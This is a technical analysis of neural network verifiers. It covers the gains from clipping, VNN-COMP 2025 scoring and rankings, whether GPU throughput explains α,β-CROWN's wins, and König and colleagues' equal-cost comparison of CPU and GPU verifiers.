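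| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping helped in every column, and its gains added to those from BICCOS, which is plausible because the two methods tighten different parts of the relaxation. Some of the differences are only a few properties, though. BICCOS proved 125 of the CIFAR-100 properties in its own paper and 121 here, so a gap of three or four between two methods may come from the setup. The gain of 10 properties from adding clipping to BICCOS on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to the setup.

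Clipping also works for networks without ReLUs, since any split of a neuron's input gives a linear constraint. On a small vision transformer, an image network that includes softmax layers, clipping raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61%. The search needed nearly 45% fewer subdomains, and the average time on proved properties fell from 22 to 11 seconds. These reductions are similar in proportion, so clipping added little or no time per subdomain.

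## What the VNN-COMP rankings show about throughput

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, who belong to the team that develops it. It bounds subdomains in large batches on a GPU, so its record looks like evidence that throughput decides who wins. The organisers do not measure subdomains per second, so testing this idea means looking at where each verifier gained and lost points. The 2025 results are detailed enough for that.

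### How the competition scores a verifier

The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list three types that cost about the same, from which each team picks one:

| Machine | Virtual CPU cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB |
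| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G with 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |

A team that chooses a machine without a GPU gets 64 CPU cores instead of 8 or 32, but the extra cores help only if its tool can use them on a single problem. In Wang and colleagues' test, β-CROWN ran only about 10% faster on 16 cores than on one.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Earlier competitions also gave a bonus for speed, but the 2025 competition did not, so a verifier gained points from higher throughput only on problems that it would otherwise not have finished within the time limit.

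Each benchmark, a set of related problems, counts equally towards the final score. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion. A problem in a small benchmark is therefore worth far more than one in a large benchmark. The cersyve benchmark, where tools try to prove that controllers are safe, has 12 problems, each worth about 8.3 points of the final score. The safenlp benchmark, which covers sentence classifiers, has 1,080 problems worth about 0.09 points each.

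A single wrong answer can also reduce a verifier's score on a small benchmark to zero. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, solved 11 of the 12 cersyve problems and got the other one wrong. That left it with 110 − 150 = −40 points, for a benchmark score of zero. Without the wrong answer it would have scored 91.7.

### The 2025 ranking

The main part of the competition, the regular track, had 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams had voted for, so the highest possible score was 1,600. The table also shows how many benchmarks each tool entered and its average score on those.

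| Place | Tool | Machine | Score | Benchmarks | Average | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1566.9 | 16 | 97.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | GPU | 1430.2 | 16 | 89.4 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CPU | 1228.4 | 15 | 81.9 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| 4 | CORA | GPU | 987.2 | 14 | 70.5 | 926 | 946 |
| 5 | NNV | GPU | 796.4 | 15 | 53.1 | 747 | 354 |
| 6 | nnenum | CPU | 740.3 | 11 | 67.3 | 810 | 786 |
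| 7 | SobolBox | CPU | 593.3 | 9 | 65.9 | 1,122 | 317 |

All the GPU tools ran on the A10G machine. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with a technique from SAT solvers (programs for logical formulas), learning a new constraint from each contradiction it finds. PyRAT and CORA enclose the possible values of each layer in zonotopes, which are symmetric many-sided shapes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which are more general but require solving LPs. SobolBox only samples inputs, so the properties it reports as proved are educated guesses.

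NNV runs on the GPU machine but does almost all of its computation on the CPU. It uses the GPU only for a statistical method that gives probabilistic guarantees. A comparison of GPU and CPU tools should therefore not count NNV's fifth place as a GPU result.

GPU verifiers also did well in earlier years. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) notes that De Palma and colleagues' BaDNB came third in 2021 as part of a larger framework. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced broadly the same procedures for the seventh competition, in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers again ran every tool on Amazon machines, using parameters from the tools' authors.

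### Where throughput probably mattered

The top two tools both run branch and bound on a GPU, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU bound propagation. Any effect of throughput should be easiest to see in proofs, because a verifier can often find a counterexample without computing any bounds. The table shows how many problems each tool proved on seven of the benchmarks. A dash means that the tool has no result.

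| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | NeuralSAT (GPU) | PyRAT (CPU) | CORA (GPU) | nnenum (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | 194 | 120 | 40 | – | 22 |
| TinyImageNet | 137 | 116 | 68 | 0 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 87 | 61 | 0 | – |
| sat-relu | 50 | 50 | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| cersyve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – |
| malbeware | 131 | 127 | 121 | 88 | 125 |
| safenlp | 433 | 425 | 331 | 338 | 340 |

The case for throughput is strongest on nn4sys. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties even without clipping, averaging about 23,000 subdomains and 8 seconds per property. A verifier that took 56 times as long per subdomain, as one CPU core did in Wang and colleagues' test on Base, would need more than seven minutes for the average property, but the six-hour cap on the whole benchmark allows an average of at most 111 seconds.

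This calculation shows only that a slow verifier would struggle on nn4sys. PyRAT and nnenum may have low counts for other reasons too, since some of these networks have a complicated structure that not every method handles well.

The cersyve and sat-relu results fit the same explanation. Both benchmarks use small networks and test properties over the whole range of possible inputs instead of a small region around one input. Each sat-relu network encodes a random logical formula, and the verifier must determine whether any input satisfies it. CORA, which splits inputs and neurons in batches on the GPU, proved all 50 properties that hold, while PyRAT and nnenum proved nine each. α,β-CROWN also proved all 50, but it may have used its MILP mode for small networks, which does not depend on GPU throughput.

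### PyRAT ahead of CORA

If throughput alone determined the ranking, CORA should have beaten PyRAT, because CORA runs all its operations in batches on a GPU. PyRAT finished 241 points ahead instead. The gap breaks down as follows:

| Benchmark | PyRAT's lead over CORA |
|---|---|
| cgan and nn4sys, where CORA has no result | 120.6 |
| TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 | 96.0 |
| cersyve, where CORA had one wrong answer | 66.7 |
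| malbeware | 28.0 |
| eight other benchmarks | about 7 |
| soundnessbench, which PyRAT did not enter | −36.0 |
| sat-relu | −41.0 |

More than three quarters of the gap is unrelated to speed. Half comes from the two benchmarks without a CORA result, and more than a quarter comes from one wrong answer.

The two image benchmarks do reveal a weakness in CORA's bounds. Their networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed the images that plain CROWN can prove, so every remaining problem needs splitting or tighter bounds. CORA proved none of them within the limit of 100 seconds per problem, while PyRAT proved 61 in one benchmark and 68 in the other. CORA's bounds are probably so loose on networks of this size that splitting hardly improves them, which was also the problem with Xu and colleagues' untuned bounds.

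The relusplitter benchmark, which was not part of the regular track, shows this too. It uses networks from older benchmarks, rewritten so that some stable neurons become unstable but the networks still compute the same functions. This forces a verifier to split more. α,β-CROWN proved 151 of these problems, PyRAT 61, nnenum 22 and CORA 6.

It is unclear whether PyRAT ran on a GPU. Kaulen and colleagues list it on the machine without one, but PyRAT's description in the same document mentions "fast GPU computation" for larger ReLU networks. If PyRAT did use a GPU, then all of the top four tools did, and its third place would not be evidence against the throughput explanation. The comparison with CORA would still show that batching on a GPU is not enough by itself.

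### Benchmarks where CPU tools kept up

Tools listed on the CPU machine reached the top score on six of the 16 benchmarks. The table leaves out SobolBox because its proofs are not reliable.

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Problems | CPU tools with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | advising aircraft on avoiding collisions | 186 | nnenum |
| cgan | generating images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | PyRAT |
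| collins-rul-cnn | predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | nnenum, PyRAT |
| linearizenn | steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 60 | nnenum, PyRAT |
| tllverifybench | synthetic functions of two inputs | 32 | PyRAT |
| metaroom | recognising indoor objects | 100 | PyRAT |

On the first five, α,β-CROWN also solved every problem, so the tools tied and higher throughput could not have earned more points. Four of these benchmarks have at most five inputs, and the robustness problems in the fifth, collins-rul-cnn, change 2 to 16 inputs. With so few inputs, even a CPU can search the input region thoroughly. nnenum solved all 186 acasxu problems within 116 seconds each, although the original verification of these networks took days on some properties.

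PyRAT's small lead on metaroom was probably not real. It proved 97 properties, compared with 94 each for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, but two of its proofs counted as wrong when the organisers checked counterexamples less strictly.

CPU tools also came close on some large networks. The vggnet16 benchmark, which was outside the regular track, uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. nnenum proved 14 of its properties without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN proved 17. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps the problem manageable despite the network's size.

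### Counterexamples

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular-track problems, 1,082 (42%) of them by finding a counterexample. Gradient attacks and random sampling find many counterexamples without computing any bounds, so a tool with good bounds can still lose a large part of its score if it is poor at finding counterexamples.

The cora benchmark, which the CORA team proposed, is an extreme case. Its image classifiers come with short time limits, and most of the properties that the tools could settle are false. Here are the results of three tools:

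| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 22 | 131 | 100 |
| NNV | 19 | 57 | 49.7 |
| nnenum | 19 | 4 | 15.0 |

nnenum proved almost as many properties as α,β-CROWN, but it scored only 15 because it found four counterexamples. A faster bounding method would have gained it at most a few points.

Counterexample search matters less among the top three. α,β-CROWN found 64 more counterexamples than PyRAT, and 50 of those came from soundnessbench, which PyRAT did not enter. α,β-CROWN also completed 419 more proofs than PyRAT.

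### Wrong answers

The organisers scored the competition twice because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Rounding can cause this when the output is very close to the limit. The official ranking accepts a counterexample only if the output violates the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers rerun the network. The alternative ranking accepts violations within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

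| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark, and nnenum overtook NNV. The largest change was on CIFAR-100. NNV claimed to prove 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so their results conflict on at least 19. Under the exact check, NNV lost no points and came first, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which scored 67.9. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV probably used its statistical method here, since its exact methods do not scale well to networks of this size.

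soundnessbench tests for false proofs directly. Its authors hid a counterexample in every problem, so any claimed proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but also claimed 12 proofs, and CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. Under the exact check these 30 false proofs still earned 10 points each. All of CORA's 36 points on this benchmark came from them.

### The choice of benchmarks

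Any team can propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the 16 in the regular track: nn4sys (with outside collaborators), CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and soundnessbench. Removing them leaves the order of the top four unchanged but nearly closes the gap between the first two:

| Tool | All 16 benchmarks | Without these four |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1199.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1178.0 |
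| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1103.6 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 943.0 |

These four benchmarks account for 116 of the 137 points separating α,β-CROWN from NeuralSAT. This does not necessarily mean that they favour whoever proposed them. At least half the teams voted for each of them, and on many of the other 12 the top tools solve nearly everything. The leaders' scores can only differ much on harder problems, and the α,β-CROWN team supplied a large share of those. Other teams did not always do well on the benchmarks they proposed. CORA came fourth on the cora benchmark, which α,β-CROWN won, and nnenum came fifth on cgan, which its own team proposed.

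On the four benchmarks, almost a third of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT came from penalties for wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave four wrong answers on CIFAR-100 and one on TinyImageNet, and it would have scored about 40 points more without the penalties.

### Tuning and tighter bounds

Teams may choose different parameters for each benchmark, as the α,β-CROWN team did for ACAS and ml4acopf (see the batch-size section), but they must do so before the organisers publish the final problems. NNV and PyRAT also switch methods between benchmarks. The NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning, and it still reached 91% of the winner's score, so tuning may explain part of the winner's lead over NeuralSAT but isn't necessary for a high score.

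α,β-CROWN also uses cuts and clipping, and Zhou and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how many points these were worth. On CIFAR-100, cuts and clipping together raised the number of proofs by 12, and on TinyImageNet by 9. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 13 more properties than NeuralSAT on CIFAR-100 and 21 more on TinyImageNet. Tighter bounds could thus account for nearly all of the lead in proofs on CIFAR-100 and less than half of it on TinyImageNet. The tests ran on different hardware and possibly on different images, so these shares are only approximate.

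NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN ran on the same type of machine, so hardware did not cause the gap between them. One may still bound more subdomains per second because its software is better, but the published results do not include subdomain counts.

### The Leiden comparison

König and colleagues compared verifiers outside the competition, running each tool with its default settings, as a user without special expertise would. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested the robustness of each on 100 images. Their main results use ε = 0.012.

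Five CPU verifiers, including nnenum and Marabou, ran on one core each. The three GPU verifiers, β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB, ran on a GTX 1080 Ti. Every run had a one-hour limit.

König and colleagues also compared the verifiers at equal cost, using Amazon's prices for similar machines. These were $2.176 per hour with a GPU and $0.0464 without, a factor of 46.9, so the GPU verifiers got only 77 seconds per problem. The CPU verifiers, which ran on one core, kept their full hour. König and colleagues describe this comparison as illustrative because it depends on many assumptions.

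It also works as a test of throughput. Cutting the time limit by a factor of 47 has about the same effect as making a verifier 47 times slower. The table shows how many of the 2,500 ReLU problems per dataset each GPU verifier solved with each limit:

| Verifier | MNIST, 1 hour | MNIST, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 1 hour | CIFAR-10, 77 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |
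| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |

The largest loss was 5%, for BaDNB on CIFAR-10, and β-CROWN lost only two problems on MNIST. Most problems in this collection were either solved within a minute or still unsolved after an hour, so throughput could affect few of the results. The competition's image benchmarks probably have more problems between these extremes, because their creators filter out the easy ones.

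Software support made a much larger difference. BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 problems but fewer than half of the MNIST problems, mainly because it could not process some network structures or failed with other technical errors. The CPU verifiers also failed on most CIFAR-10 problems because of errors, so their low totals there are weak evidence of CPU speed. The best of them, Neurify, solved 915.

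At equal cost, GPU verifiers still solved the most ReLU problems on both datasets. On MNIST, β-CROWN solved 2,245, and the best CPU verifier, VeriNet, solved 1,799. VeriNet did better on MNIST networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons, solving 556 of 600 tanh problems and 581 of 600 sigmoid problems, while β-CROWN solved 319 and 306.

König and colleagues also counted the problems that only one of the eight verifiers could solve. They did this at equal cost over nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04. On the MNIST ReLU networks, these were the shares of such problems:

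| Verifier | Hardware | Share of the problems that only one verifier solved |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | CPU | 44% |
| VeriNet | CPU | 24% |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 14% |
| BaDNB | GPU | 10% |
| Neurify | CPU | 4% |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 3% |

β-CROWN solved more problems than any other verifier, but most of them were problems that others could solve too. Marabou solved only half as many, yet it contributed the most that nobody else could solve. Its contribution grew with ε, and it was even larger when König and colleagues counted only proofs and left out counterexamples. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, by contrast, the GPU verifiers accounted for practically all the problems that only one verifier solved.

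Because the verifiers have different strengths, splitting the time between two of them can solve more problems than giving it all to one. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet and Neurify together solved 963 problems with half an hour each, while Neurify alone solved 915 in an hour and VeriNet alone solved 841.

König and colleagues then applied the same analysis to the 2022 competition. β-CROWN dominated the other GPU verifiers almost completely, but Marabou, running on a CPU, still solved several problems on convolutional and residual networks that β-CROWN did not. König and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results mainly to the number and variety of networks, since the 2022 competition used only 17 for this type of problem. The teams had also adapted their tools to the competition's benchmarks, whereas König and colleagues used default settings.

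They also point out that the two kinds of hardware are hard to compare because a CPU verifier can work on a separate problem on every core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole GPU for one problem. The competition gives each problem its own time limit, which rewards finishing a single problem quickly, but a user with thousands of properties to check may care more about the total cost. Kaulen and colleagues list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future competitions, which could let a 64-core machine work on 64 problems at once.
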